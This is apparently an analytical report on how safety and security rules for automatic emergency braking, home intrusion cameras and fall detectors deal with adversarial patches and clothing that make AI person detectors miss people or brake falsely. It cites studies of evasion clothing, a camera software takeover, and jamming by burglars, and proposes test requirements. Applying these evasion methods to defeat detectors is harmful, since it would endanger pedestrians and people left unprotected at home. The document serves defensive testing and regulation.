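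Manufacturers want the rule changed as well as delayed. The Alliance challenged it in court in January 2025, and the National Law Review reports that the court paused the case the following month while the government reviewed the rule. *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report on Boursorama, says the Alliance's head, John Bozzella, welcomed the new proposal. He also said that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably, and that manufacturers might withdraw some models. The group's main example is the requirement to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h. Much of the dispute is therefore about braking for other cars, but the delay would apply equally to pedestrian braking.

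Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance groups, calls the delay of the automatic emergency braking (AEB) deadline unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and that manufacturers had more than five years to prepare. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to introduce self-driving cars sooner, since those cars rely on automatic braking.

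The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most carmakers installed these systems under a voluntary commitment from 2016, which IIHS describes as requiring only basic performance. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph (16 km/h) in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, and the test involved another vehicle, not a pedestrian. Many current systems do much better, but a car with automatic braking may still fail to meet FMVSS 127. The stronger argument for keeping the deadline is that manufacturers may improve low-light performance faster if they have to.

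NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. It has proposed a procedure for checking that cars detect malfunctions. None of the changes in its announcement concerns deliberate attacks.

### European tests

UN Regulation 152 covers automatic braking in cars and vans in the European Union and many other countries. An approval authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, whereas US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA can test them afterwards. In the pedestrian tests, a child dummy crosses the road at 5 km/h while the car approaches at 20 to 60 km/h. The car must avoid the dummy in the slower tests but may hit it at a reduced speed in the faster ones. The tests take place in daylight, at 2,000 lux or more.

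The regulation also allows some of the variation that NHTSA rejected. Testers run each scenario twice and can add a third run if one fails, as long as no more than 10% of all the pedestrian runs fail. The regulation describes this as testing the system's robustness, meaning its consistency between runs rather than its resistance to attack. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully say that its car had passed a robustness test even if nobody had tested it against attacks.

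Euro NCAP is a consumer rating programme, so a car does not have to pass its tests to be sold. It uses more pedestrian scenarios than Regulation 152, including a car turning into a side road and, in some cases, darkness. Cars earn points according to how well they avoid the dummy or reduce their speed, so a car can hit it in one scenario and still receive a good overall rating. The programme revised its protocols for 2026. It can change its tests more quickly than lawmakers can change regulations, so it may be a more realistic place to introduce dummies in unusual clothing.

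### Accidents and attacks fall under different frameworks

ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers hazards that occur even when every component works as designed. It requires developers to look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the design, and to reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. One example is reflective strips that make a detector miss a road worker. Developers must also look for dangerous situations they don't yet know about, which requires more than a fixed list of track tests.

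ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. A worker's jacket that happens to confuse the car clearly belongs in the safety analysis, but if somebody designed the same jacket to deceive the car, the safety team could leave it to the security team, even though the camera records the same image in both cases.

The security team will probably follow ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, which requires a threat analysis. For a printed pattern, the team might first identify what needs protection, here the correct operation of the brakes, and describe how an attack could affect it. It would then rate the possible harm and the attack's feasibility. One common method rates feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment the attacker needs, which are much the same details as in the threat model described earlier. Finally,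 the team would decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

The result depends heavily on the feasibility rating. A team could rate the attack as practical, citing the simulation in which redesigned T-shirts usually led to collisions. Or it could accept the risk without testing its own detector, citing the test of commercial cars in which most attacks on traffic signs failed. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't prescribe particular technical solutions, so either decision could be compatible with the standard if the team documents its reasoning.

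UN Regulation 155 makes this kind of analysis a condition of approval in the EU and other countries that apply the regulation. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity, a risk assessment for each vehicle type, and enough tests to show that its security measures work. The approval authority checks some of those measures by testing a vehicle. The regulation's annex lists threats that the manufacturer must consider, mostly attacks on servers, wireless connections, software updates and data inside the vehicle.

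It is debatable whether a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern counts as a threat under Regulation 155, which defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles from cyber threats to their electrical or electronic components. The pattern makes an electronic system produce a wrong output, but the attacker never connects to the system or changes its data. Manufacturers have to consider relevant threats beyond those in the annex, so a cautious manufacturer would include the pattern. The regulation does not specify how many patterns to test, the test distance or the maximum failure rate.

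ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, manage the training and test data, and build a reasoned case that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 is the most natural place for a limit on a detector's errors under attack. But developers derive the requirements themselves, so such a limit depends on whether their analysis includes an attacker.

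### The EU AI Act reaches cars only indirectly

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, has the legal wording closest to an adversarial requirement. Where appropriate, providers need measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples. A printed patch fits this description well. The article does not prescribe a test or a pass mark.

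Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, however. The Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of its provisions. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. The wording on adversarial inputs could therefore bind carmakers only if the Commission put it into a vehicle rule, and the Commission would have some freedom in how to do so.

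### Putting an attacker into a vehicle test

Adding one adversarial pattern to FMVSS 127 would be easy but not very useful. US law requires safety standards to be objective, so NHTSA would have to specify the pattern in advance. Manufacturers could then train their detectors to recognise it, and an attacker would use a different one. If the rule instead required cars to resist every possible pattern, no test could show that a car complied. A better rule would specify the attacker's resources and let independent testers look for a pattern that defeats the detector.

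The table illustrates what such a requirement could look like for false braking, which is generally easier to cause than a missed pedestrian. All its numbers are assumptions except the braking threshold, which comes from the US false-activation tests.

| Part | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone with no access to the car's electronics or software, who can rent the same model for four weeks and spend $5,000 in total |
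| What they can change | One flat printed picture of up to 1 m², placed beside the lane before the car arrives |
| Failure | Automatic braking adds more than 0.25 g of deceleration when nothing is in or about to enter the car's path |
| Conditions | Dry, straight road in daylight, at 30 to 60 km/h |
| Limit | At most 1 failure per 100 passes with the most effective picture the testers find |
| Braking for real people | The same software version passes all the pedestrian tests in FMVSS 127 |

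Without the last row, a manufacturer could meet the limit by making the car less likely to brake for anyone. The testers should also choose the most effective picture in one set of runs and measure its failure rate in another, because a picture that did well by chance in the first set will tend to look stronger than it is. They should include an ordinary photograph of a person, because if it stops the car as often as an optimised pattern does, an attacker needs no technical skill.

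Demonstrating the limit of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence would take about 300 passes without a failure, which seems feasible on a track. But that limit may be too lenient for a picture that stays beside a busy road. If 1,000 susceptible cars pass it each day, ten of them could brake hard for no reason. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would reduce that to one car every ten days, but demonstrating it would take about 30,000 passes, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation.

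## Home monitoring: intruders, falls and false alarms

A car brakes by itself, but a home camera usually only sends a message, and a person then has to decide what to do. Intrusion cameras and fall detectors both work this way and can use the same model. An intrusion camera looks for people who may not want to be found, while a fall detector watches somebody who normally wants to be seen. A missed detection helps a burglar in the first case and may leave somebody lying on the floor without help in the second.

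In 2019, Thys and colleagues considered ordinary accuracy tests sufficient where attacks are unlikely, such as in fall detection for elderly people, but saw attacks as a real problem for cameras meant to prevent break-ins. This distinction holds up fairly well for printed patterns, but less well for other ways of disabling a camera.

### From movement to a response

A home camera usually runs its person detector only after it detects motion, either by sensing a moving heat source or by comparing successive images. This saves power and avoids alerts for passing cats. The camera then sends an alert if the detector's score for a person exceeds a threshold. *AI'll Be Watching You* (Tracey, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), a study for the security company HiddenLayer, examines a low-cost camera whose model distinguishes people, vehicles, pets, packages and faces. The camera's alert threshold for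 people is 0.5.

The alert then travels over the home's internet connection to the owner's phone. The owner has to notice it, look at the picture, decide that it shows a stranger, and call somebody who can get there in time.

A printed pattern affects only the person score. It does not hide heat or movement, so an owner who has chosen to be alerted to all movement will still receive an alert.

### One detection can be enough

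An intruder has to stay below the threshold in every frame the camera analyses. Suppose a pattern hides someone in 65% of frames, independently of the other frames, and the camera analyses 20 frames during the visit. The chance of going undetected in all 20 is 0.65²⁰, or about 0.02%. The calculation is the same as for a run of misses that makes a tracker lose someone, except that this run has to last the whole visit.

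The 65% comes from *DAP* (Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which presents a patch that resembles an ordinary picture and tolerates creases. The abstract describes the target as YOLOv3-tiny, a small detector "deployed in edge-based smart cameras", which run the model themselves. The supplement describes a simpler test, with 100 photographs of one person holding a printed patch. The detector missed the person in 65% of cases when the paper was crumpled and 75% when it was flat. YOLOv7, a larger detector, missed them in 52%. The test involved no motion trigger or alert, so it doesn't show how a finished camera would perform.

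Guesmi and colleagues also filmed one person wearing the patch on a T-shirt about three metres away. They report that the patch caused 92% of the misses, but by their own formulas, this figure and another in the same table, 40%, should add up to 100%. The results make more sense if the detector missed the person in 92% of frames with the patch visible and in 40% of frames while the wearer covered it with a hand. If so, the detector was unreliable at this distance even without an attack, and the patch accounts for misses in only about half of the frames.

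Smaller patches are also less effective. In a digital test, halving the patch's size relative to the person raised the detector's average precision from 7% to 59%, so a small logo on a jacket would probably have little effect.

### When misses come together

The intruder's chance of escape is 0.02% if the frames are independent, which is the worst case for the intruder. If detection succeeded or failed in all 20 frames together, the chance would be 65%. A recent clothing test gives a rough idea of where real visits fall between these two figures.

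In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) designed a patterned shirt, trousers and hat to hide the wearer from a person detector throughout a walk. Their optimisation gives extra weight to the frames where the detector's confidence is highest, since these would raise an alarm. They filmed the clothes indoors and outdoors from 12 directions, with a camera 2.5 to 3 m high and about 3 m from the wearer at the start. Each clip lasted about three seconds and had roughly 180 frames.

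YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames on average. The wearer stayed hidden throughout 39.6% of clips, or 19 of the 48 per set of clothes, even though the test for a whole clip was stricter than the one for single frames. If frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden for a whole 180-frame clip would be about 2 in a trillion (0.862¹⁸⁰). The detector found the wearer in about 23% of frames in the other 29 clips, so the misses were concentrated in particular clips.

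A version optimised without the extra weighting hid the wearer in 71.3% of frames but in only 4.2% of clips, or two out of 48. The weighted version hid the wearer in modestly more frames, but that was enough to raise an intruder's chance of staying hidden for a whole clip from almost none to fair. The study's results tables include no ordinary clothing, and a camera looking steeply down might miss some people anyway. However, the unweighted version's results suggest that it would rarely miss them for a whole clip.

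With only 48 clips, the true share could be from about 27% to 54%. The clothes were also designed to fool YOLOv3, and a burglar may not know which model a camera uses. On four other detectors, the share of hidden frames ranged from 63% to 84%.

A camera that analyses few frames makes escape easier. The table shows the chance of avoiding every detection if frames are independent.

| Frames analysed | Pattern hides 65% of frames | Pattern hides 86% of frames |
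|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 86% |
| 3 | 27% | 64% |
| 5 | 12% | 47% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 5% |

A battery-powered camera might analyse one frame a second to save energy, which would leave only three frames in a three-second walk to the door. Twenty frames would also be more useful spread over a longer visit than taken consecutively, because the person's pose and distance would change more between them.

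A fixed camera also helps the intruder. Its height and angle don't change, so someone who has studied it can choose the approach on which the pattern works best, and can buy the same model to rehearse. A second camera covering the same path from another side would remove much of this advantage.

Newer patterns depend less on the angle. In physical tests, the tiled camouflage by Wang and colleagues had a success rate above 90% from most directions around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The tests in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* also covered all directions, at distances of 2 to 15 m, a range that covers most front gardens. Yan and colleagues tested their printed patch, TriPatch, at up to 1.5 m. It might hide someone from a doorbell camera, since visitors stand about that close, but an intruder would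 first have to approach from farther away, where the patch was not tested.

These results cover detectors and don't show whether a home system would send an alert. In their review, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) say tests should report whether an attack keeps working over time, works with different cameras and distances, and uses something a person could plausibly wear. The lack of night tests is a particular problem for home monitoring, because many home cameras switch to infrared lighting after dark. Dyes of different colours can look alike in infrared, so a pattern that works by day may partly disappear.

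### A test on a consumer camera

Unlike most researchers, Tracey and colleagues tested the detection model from a commercially available camera. They held printed pictures of other objects in front of a person. One picture lowered the person score to 0.45, just below the alert threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.81 when the researchers blanked out the picture in the same photograph. With another picture, the model detected no person, but the score was 0.82 after blanking. The blanked area covered just as much of the body, so the content of the pictures caused the difference.

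However, the effect varied with distance and with the angle of the picture, and Tracey and colleagues concluded that the pictures were not viable for a realistic attack. SC Media's news report on the work, *AI trickery* (2024), likewise says the researchers considered the method too impractical to threaten camera owners. They had not optimised the pictures pixel by pixel, so the test is weak evidence of how well the camera would resist an optimised pattern. A score of 0.45 is also close enough to the threshold that a small change in position could have triggered an alert.

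### What burglars do instead

Covering the face is far simpler than wearing a pattern and makes the footage less useful for identifying a burglar, but the camera may still send an alert because the rest of the body is visible. A burglar can also enter from a side that no camera covers, or disrupt the connection so that the alert never arrives. None of these methods requires knowledge of the model.

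Most burglars also seem to plan too little to use an adversarial pattern. Blevins, Kuhns and Lee (2012) surveyed 422 imprisoned burglars in three US states for *Understanding Decisions to Burglarize from the Offender's Perspective*. About 12% said they typically planned their burglaries, 41% usually acted on the spur of the moment, and 37% said it varied. When they did plan, nearly half carried out the burglary within a day. Designing and printing adversarial clothing takes much longer than that, although buying it ready-made would not.

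About 60% of the burglars surveyed said an alarm would make them look for another target. About half of those who discovered one after starting would give up. A visible alarm or camera can therefore prevent some burglaries before its detector is triggered, even if a pattern could fool that detector. About one in five burglars reported cutting telephone or alarm wires in advance. The men who planned more carefully were also more willing to try to disable an alarm, so the burglars most likely to consider a pattern already know of another way to defeat an alarm.

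The survey is limited because all the respondents had been caught at some point and they answered before cheap smart cameras became common. Security Magazine (2013) reports that an alarm industry foundation paid for the research, which is a reason to be especially cautious about the deterrent effect. The finding that most burglars plan little seems less likely to reflect the sponsor's interests.

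More recent reports describe burglars who block wireless signals. Los Angeles police warned residents that burglars had used jammers to disable wireless cameras and alarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *LAPD warns residents after spike in burglaries using Wi-Fi jammers*. Jammers are cheap, but using them is illegal in the United States. In a Massachusetts case reported by Fortune (2024), the district attorney accused a burglary ring of concealing its members' identities, avoiding alarms and using jammers. Moneywise describes a couple who had no footage of their burglary. Police told them the intruders had "most likely" shut off the Wi-Fi.

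These reports are warnings, accusations and suspicions, and they don't show what share of burglaries involve jamming. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, thinks home burglars will probably exploit smart devices more often in future. Even so, there is more evidence that burglars disrupt connections than that they wear adversarial patterns, which none of these reports mentions.

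When jamming takes a camera offline, the system can report the loss as a possible attack, but a camera facing a patterned jacket keeps working normally. That advantage could appeal to a burglar who plans carefully and wants the owner to suspect nothing for several hours. Alarm grades, which rank systems partly by the skill of the intruders they should resist, also distinguish opportunists from experts.

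### Who would interfere with a care camera

An intruder alarm may need only one detection to show that a stranger is in the garden, but a fall detector has to find the person often enough to recognise that they have fallen and not got up. Suppose it needs to find them in at least half of 20 frames. If the model has a 65% chance of missing them in each frame, independently of the others, it will recognise the fall only about 12% of the time. With the same miss rate, an alarm that needs one detection would miss an intruder in all 20 frames about 0.02% of the time.

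Even without an attacker, a fall detector can miss a person on the floor because a blanket or table hides them, or because their dressing gown happens to disrupt detection. Testing fall detectors with ordinary clothes and furniture is therefore more urgent than testing them with optimised patterns.

Thys and colleagues are probably right that few people would use a pattern against a fall detector. The person who might fall would have to wear it, and most such people want help. Someone who lives with or looks after them could give them a garment with the pattern, but would have easier ways to disable the camera. The following cases are inferred from who would have a motive and access, rather than drawn from recorded incidents.

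A violent partner or relative may want to keep an injury from being recorded or stop the victim from getting help. They often have access to the camera and know its password, so they can unplug the camera, mute its alerts or delete the video. They may also use the camera to watch the victim, and a more reliable detector would then make the abuse easier.

A carer might turn a camera away to hide neglect or theft. More often, a carer probably interferes for convenience, for instance by silencing an alarm that has gone off falsely all week. The monitored person may also cover the camera for privacy, which is reasonable but stops the fall detector from working.

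An outsider who takes over a camera or its account has more options. Tracey and colleagues gained control of the consumer camera's software and could then suppress its person detections or make it report a person as a package. An attacker with this much control does not need a printed pattern. However, the researchers had physical access to the cameras, so their work does not show that a stranger could do the same over the internet. An attacker who reached the manufacturer's servers instead might disable monitoring in many homes at once.

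| Attacker | Likely aim | Access | Use of an adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar acting on impulse | Take something and leave unrecognised | The outside of the home | Very unlikely, since it needs preparation |
| Burglar who plans | Cause no alert and leave no usable footage | The outside of the home, and a camera of the same model to practise on | Possible against a known camera |
| Abusive household member | Prevent a record or a call for help, or watch the victim | The camera, its power supply and its account | Unnecessary |
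| Carer | Have fewer alarms, or hide neglect or theft | The camera and perhaps its settings | Unnecessary |
| Remote attacker | Watch the home, demand money or disable the system | The account, the device's software or the servers | Unnecessary |

The remark from 2019 is therefore sound as a claim about patterns, but fall detectors still need protection against people who already have access. For example, a care system could notify a second person whenever somebody covers the camera, disconnects it or mutes its alerts. The choice of that person matters, because a warning sent only to the abuser or the carer would achieve nothing.

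### False alarms and muted alerts

A home camera that correctly ignores 98% of motion events involving no person can still produce alerts that are almost always false, because burglaries are rare. Suppose cars, cats, moving branches and the like trigger 50 such events a day, and the camera wrongly reports a person in 2% of them. The owner gets one false alert a day, or 365 a year. If the home had a burglary once every ten years, there would be 3,650 false alerts for each real one.

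Sending an alert after a single detection makes false alerts more likely. If the camera analyses 20 frames per event, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame causes a false alert in 2% of events. If frames were independent, requiring detections in two frames would reduce false alerts to about one every 100 days. The intruder's chance of avoiding an alert with the 65% pattern would rise from 0.02% to only 0.2%. But false detections cluster, just as misses do. A coat on a washing line may look like a person in every frame, in which case requiring a second detection would not prevent the false alert.

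Many correct alerts are no more useful to the owner than false alarms. The camera reports family members, neighbours and couriers, and a better person detector will not reduce these alerts, because they do show people. After a few weeks the owner has learned that an alert almost never requires action, while checking each one takes time and may interrupt their sleep, so it is understandable if they mute the alerts.

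Muting alerts can do more damage than a fairly successful attack on the detector. Suppose the camera sends an alert for 95% of intruders and the owner responds in time to 60% of those alerts. The owner then responds in time to 57% of intruders. An attack that lowers the detection rate to 50% would reduce that share to 30%. If the owner instead mutes the alerts and checks the phone in time for only 10% of them, the share falls to 9.5%, even though the detector works as well as before.

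A less sensitive detector could therefore make the whole system more reliable. If a higher threshold lowered the detection rate from 95% to 85% but led the owner to leave the alerts on, the system would work in 51% of burglaries. However, a higher threshold also makes the detector easier to attack. The picture that lowered the person score to 0.45 would have failed at a threshold of 0.4, but at 0.6 a weaker picture would have been enough. A manufacturer that tests only for false alarms may therefore make its camera easier to deceive. If it tests only for attacks, the camera may become so annoying that owners mute it.

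An attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose. Dela Cruz and colleagues mention attacks that flood a surveillance system with false detections or distract its operators. A patient burglar could do this without a special pattern, since a few nights of harmless alerts might persuade the owner to switch off the alerts. The camera may still record evidence of the burglary, but it would no longer warn the owner, so the burglar would gain more from covering their face than from avoiding detection.

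If a care home has 20 residents and each has one false fall alarm a day, staff would spend an hour and forty minutes a day on unnecessary visits, at five minutes per visit. If they mute the alarms in the rooms with the most false alarms, a resident who falls there at night might lie on the floor until morning.

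## Home monitoring: alarm standards, product security law and tests

Standards for burglar alarms have to consider a deliberate adversary, which vehicle track tests leave out. EN 50131, the European series of standards for intruder alarms, grades equipment by the knowledge and tools an intruder is likely to have. Consumer cameras and fall detectors come mostly under other rules, which deal with network security or patient safety.

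### Grading an alarm by its intruder

The intruder descriptions below combine Intelligent Security's alarm guide with a summary in the construction magazine Building. The last column comes from the part of the standard on passive infrared detectors, which sense a moving person's body heat. It uses the edition adopted by the Slovenian standards institute, SIST (2022).

| Grade | Expected intruder | Typical use | Must the detector report masking? |
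|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knows little about alarms and has few tools | DIY alarms | No |
| 2 | Has limited knowledge, general tools and some portable instruments | Professionally installed home alarms | No |
| 3 | Knows alarm systems well and has a full set of tools and portable electronics | Commercial premises | Yes |
| 4 | Can plan in detail and substitute parts of the alarm | Sites where security comes before everything else | Yes |

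Masking means blocking the detector with something on or very near it, such as paper, plastic or sprayed paint. The standard must be bought, and its free preview gives the requirements but not the masking test procedure. *European Guidelines Unify Existing Standards for Intrusion Detectors*, an undated trade article about an earlier edition, describes the procedure. The tester sprays the lens in bursts of up to two seconds, waits 180 seconds after each one, and checks whether the detector still responds. The tester repeats this until the detector reports the masking or stops responding. In other tests, the tester covers the front with solid material, placed directly on it or 50 mm away. The tester takes one second to do this in one run and ten seconds in another.

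The detector passes if it sends a signal within 180 seconds and keeps sending it while the material is in place. It also passes if it keeps working normally. SIST (2021), a draft of the current edition, has the same time limit. After a failure, the tester repeats the test twice, and two passes out of three are enough. A detector with an independent 50% chance of detecting masking in each run would therefore pass 62.5% of the time.

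The standard also covers evasive movement. At grade 2, the detector must detect someone walking upright at 0.3 to 2 m/s. At grade 3, it must also detect a person crawling half a metre away, and one who pauses for five seconds after every metre. However, the standard does not test evasive clothing. The test person wears close-fitting clothes, which according to the trade article must give off heat over more than 80% of their surface. A burglar in a thick insulated coat would probably be harder to detect.

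### Could the same grades apply to a person detector?

EN 50131 in its current form could not be used to grade a camera. SIST lists parts of the series for infrared, microwave, glass-break and other detectors, but none for video, and the infrared part excludes outdoor use. A burglar's patterned jacket also isn't masking, because it leaves the camera uncovered.

The principle is still useful, since a description of the intruder's knowledge and equipment is already half of a threat model. The difficulty is that making a pattern takes far more skill than wearing one. IFSEC Global, a security trade publication, describes grade 4 attackers as people who may understand reverse engineering. Somebody like that could optimise a pattern against a particular camera and sell it on a T-shirt, and a burglar who knows nothing about alarms could then wear it. A grade for person detectors should therefore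 depend on which patterns the testers may use:

| Possible grade | What the testers may try |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary clothes, hoods, umbrellas, crouching and crawling |
| 2 | Also patterns that anyone can buy or download, printed unchanged |
| 3 | Also patterns that the testers optimise on public detectors and try out on the camera |
| 4 | Also patterns optimised with full knowledge of the camera's own model |

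A camera could lose grade 2 as soon as someone published a pattern that worked on it, and a software update could raise or lower its grade. The certificate would therefore need to name a software version and have an expiry date.

### How testers measure video analytics

The best-documented public test of alarm cameras is i-LIDS, a collection of staged security footage from the UK Home Office. Its user guide, *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011), describes scenarios for abandoned bags, parked vehicles, doorways, tracking across several cameras, and a "sterile zone" between two security fences, where any person should cause an alarm. Each event-detection scenario has about 24 hours of footage for training and about 24 more for testing. The Home Office kept a third set private for its own evaluations so that manufacturers could not tune their systems to it.

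In the sterile-zone footage, people walk, run, crawl, creep, crouch, roll like a log or drag themselves along the ground, alone or in pairs. The footage also includes likely causes of false alarms (foxes, rabbits, insects on the lens and shadows through the fence), and some of it shows rain, snow or fog. It therefore covers evasive movement well. The attributes listed for each intrusion include the distance and the way of moving, but not clothing.

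A system has ten seconds to raise an alarm after a person appears. Any further alarm after that counts as false, although the evaluators log at most one false alarm every five seconds. They then calculate recall r, the share of intrusions that caused an alarm, and precision p, the share of alarms that were genuine, and combine them:

F = (1 + α) · r · p / (r + α · p)

The weight α depends on how the customer will use the system. For sterile zones it is 0.65 if the system alerts a guard, and 75 if it only triggers a recording for later review, when false alarms matter less. Suppose camera A detects 90 of 100 intrusions and raises 10 false alarms, while camera B detects 80 and raises none. For alerts, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.91, even though B misses twice as many intrusions. For recording, A still scores 0.90 but B drops to 0.80.

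A combined score like this would be a poor test for adversarial patterns. If five of the 100 intruders wore a pattern and the camera missed only those five, it would score 0.98 for alerts, even though the pattern worked every time. The results for patterned clothing need a separate limit.

Precision in such a test is also a poor guide to precision at home. Suppose a day of footage contains 100 staged intrusions, and a camera detects them all and raises one false alarm, for a precision of 99%. In the home described earlier, with 3,650 false alerts for each burglary, its precision would be about 0.03%. The number of false alarms per day would be more useful to a buyer.

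The Home Office required an F score of 0.7 to enter the evaluation but did not publish the scores that systems needed for approval. It has since withdrawn the guide. It stopped distributing the footage on 30 November 2014, when the testing organisation BRE was still offering sterile-zone evaluations.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), part 6 of the IEC 62676 series, is a new international standard for testing and grading video analytics. It separates simple functions, such as classifying an object, from complex ones, such as detecting an intrusion, loitering or a "person down". Testers vary the difficulty with darkness, bad weather, camera shake and partly hidden people. The standard also distinguishes sterile zones from places where people have good reasons to be, a category that includes most front gardens.

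The IEC sells the full text, and the free preview consists mainly of the scope and a long table of contents. The table lists tests for intrusion and for abnormal video but has no heading on adversarial patterns or evasive clothing. A clause under a more general heading could cover them, but that seems unlikely given how detailed the list is. Standards bodies in Europe have until 30 April 2027 to adopt the standard and until 30 April 2029 to withdraw any that conflict with it (SIST, 2026).

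### What device-security law covers

ETSI EN 303 645, the freely available European standard for the security of consumer internet devices, applies to smart cameras and home alarms. It covers passwords, vulnerability reports, software updates, secure communication and the protection of stored data. Its provision on validating input data concerns data that arrive through user interfaces, programming interfaces or networks, so it does not cover an adversarial jacket in front of the lens. The standard also recommends that devices keep working locally when they lose their network connection. That could preserve a recording during jamming, but it would not get an alert to the owner.

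The UK's product security regime has applied since 29 April 2024 and turns a small part of the ETSI standard into law. Manufacturers may not use universal default passwords, and they must tell customers how to report security issues and how long the product will receive security updates. A researcher could report an evasion pattern through the published contact, but none of the three requirements would oblige the manufacturer to make the detector more robust.

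Most of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, including those in products already on the market. The Act classes home security cameras, baby monitors and alarm systems as "important" products. Their manufacturers will need an outside assessment unless they fully apply harmonised standards or an equivalent scheme.

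It is harder to say whether an evasion pattern exploits a vulnerability under this Act. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law defines a cyber threat broadly, as any circumstance, event or action that could harm information systems or their users. Read literally, that includes a burglar wearing a jacket with an evasion pattern. A recital to the Act names adversarial attacks as an AI-specific vulnerability, but it refers to products that are also high-risk AI systems, which an ordinary home camera probably is not.

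The Act bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If a literal reading counted every successful pattern as one, manufacturers could hardly sell a camera with a person detector. However, a vulnerability is exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. A pattern that works only in edited images would not qualify, while one that reliably hid people from a popular doorbell camera might. Regulators will probably prefer a narrow reading, because the detailed requirements are mostly about access, data, updates and availability, but the text allows either. UN Regulation 155 is similarly unclear about cars.

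An attacker who takes over the camera's software, as Tracey and colleagues did, is clearly exploiting a vulnerability in the ordinary sense of all these rules. The rules therefore cover some of the more practical ways to disable a home camera, but leave the detector's accuracy largely to the manufacturer.

### When a fall detector is a medical device

In the EU, a fall detector is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as monitoring a disease, an injury or a disability. A camera sold to alert a relative when someone is lying on the floor can probably stay outside the Medical Devices Regulation, but the same camera would probably come under it if it were sold for monitoring people with Parkinson's disease. Identical software can therefore need very different evidence, depending on what the manufacturer claims for it.

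The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity (the share of falls that cause an alarm) or specificity (the share of other events that do not cause one). The manufacturer states how well the device performs, supports that claim with a clinical evaluation and shows that the benefits outweigh the risks. For devices above the lowest risk class, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence.

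Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, an AI medical device that needs a third-party conformity assessment counts as high-risk, so Article 15, which covers inputs designed to cause mistakes, applies to it directly. The legal requirement to resist adversarial patterns could therefore be clearer for a fall detector than for a burglar camera, although burglars have much more reason to wear such patterns than people being monitored for falls.

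### Staged falls and real ones

Most published tests of fall detectors use volunteers who fall on purpose. *Evaluation of accelerometer-based fall detection algorithms on real-world falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) tested 13 published methods on recordings of 29 real falls by patients at high risk of falling. The average sensitivity was 57%, and the best method reached 83%, much lower than the figures from staged falls. Average specificity was 83%. In one day of monitoring three of the patients, the methods produced between 3 and 85 false alarms.

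These methods used motion sensors worn on the body, so the gap may differ in size for cameras, but some of the likely causes apply to both. A healthy volunteer usually drops onto a mat in clear view, while a frail person may slide slowly off a chair and end up behind the bed.

Real falls are rarely captured on camera. Stone and Skubic (2015), in *Fall Detection in Homes of Older Adults Using the Microsoft Kinect*, collected a combined nine years of depth-camera data in 13 apartments. Of the 454 falls in the data, stunt actors performed 445 and residents had nine. If a detector caught all nine resident falls, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity to real falls was above about 72%.

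Specificity can also make a detector look better than it is. As with the home camera, a specificity of 98% can still mean a false alarm every day. A manufacturer can raise the figure by adding easy events to the test, such as someone walking across the room.

### Two sample requirements

The requirements below are examples. The ten-second limit comes from i-LIDS and the 180-second limit comes from the masking tests. The other numbers are assumptions. As in the vehicle example, the manufacturer has to meet every limit with the same software version and settings.

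| Part | Intrusion camera | Fall detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A burglar who can buy the same camera and rehearse for two weeks with $500, without access to its software or account | A household member or carer who can touch the camera and open its app |
| What the testers vary | Clothing, carried objects, route and posture, by day and night | Nightwear, blankets, furniture and lighting; they also cover, turn, unplug and mute the camera |
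| Failure | No alert within 10 seconds of a person entering the watched area | No call for help within 2 minutes when a person falls and stays down, or no warning to a second person within 180 seconds of interference |
| Permitted misses | 5% of visits in ordinary clothes, and 20% in the most effective outfit the testers find | 2% of staged falls, 10% of real falls and 5% of interference trials |
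| Permitted false alarms | One a week per home | One a month per resident |

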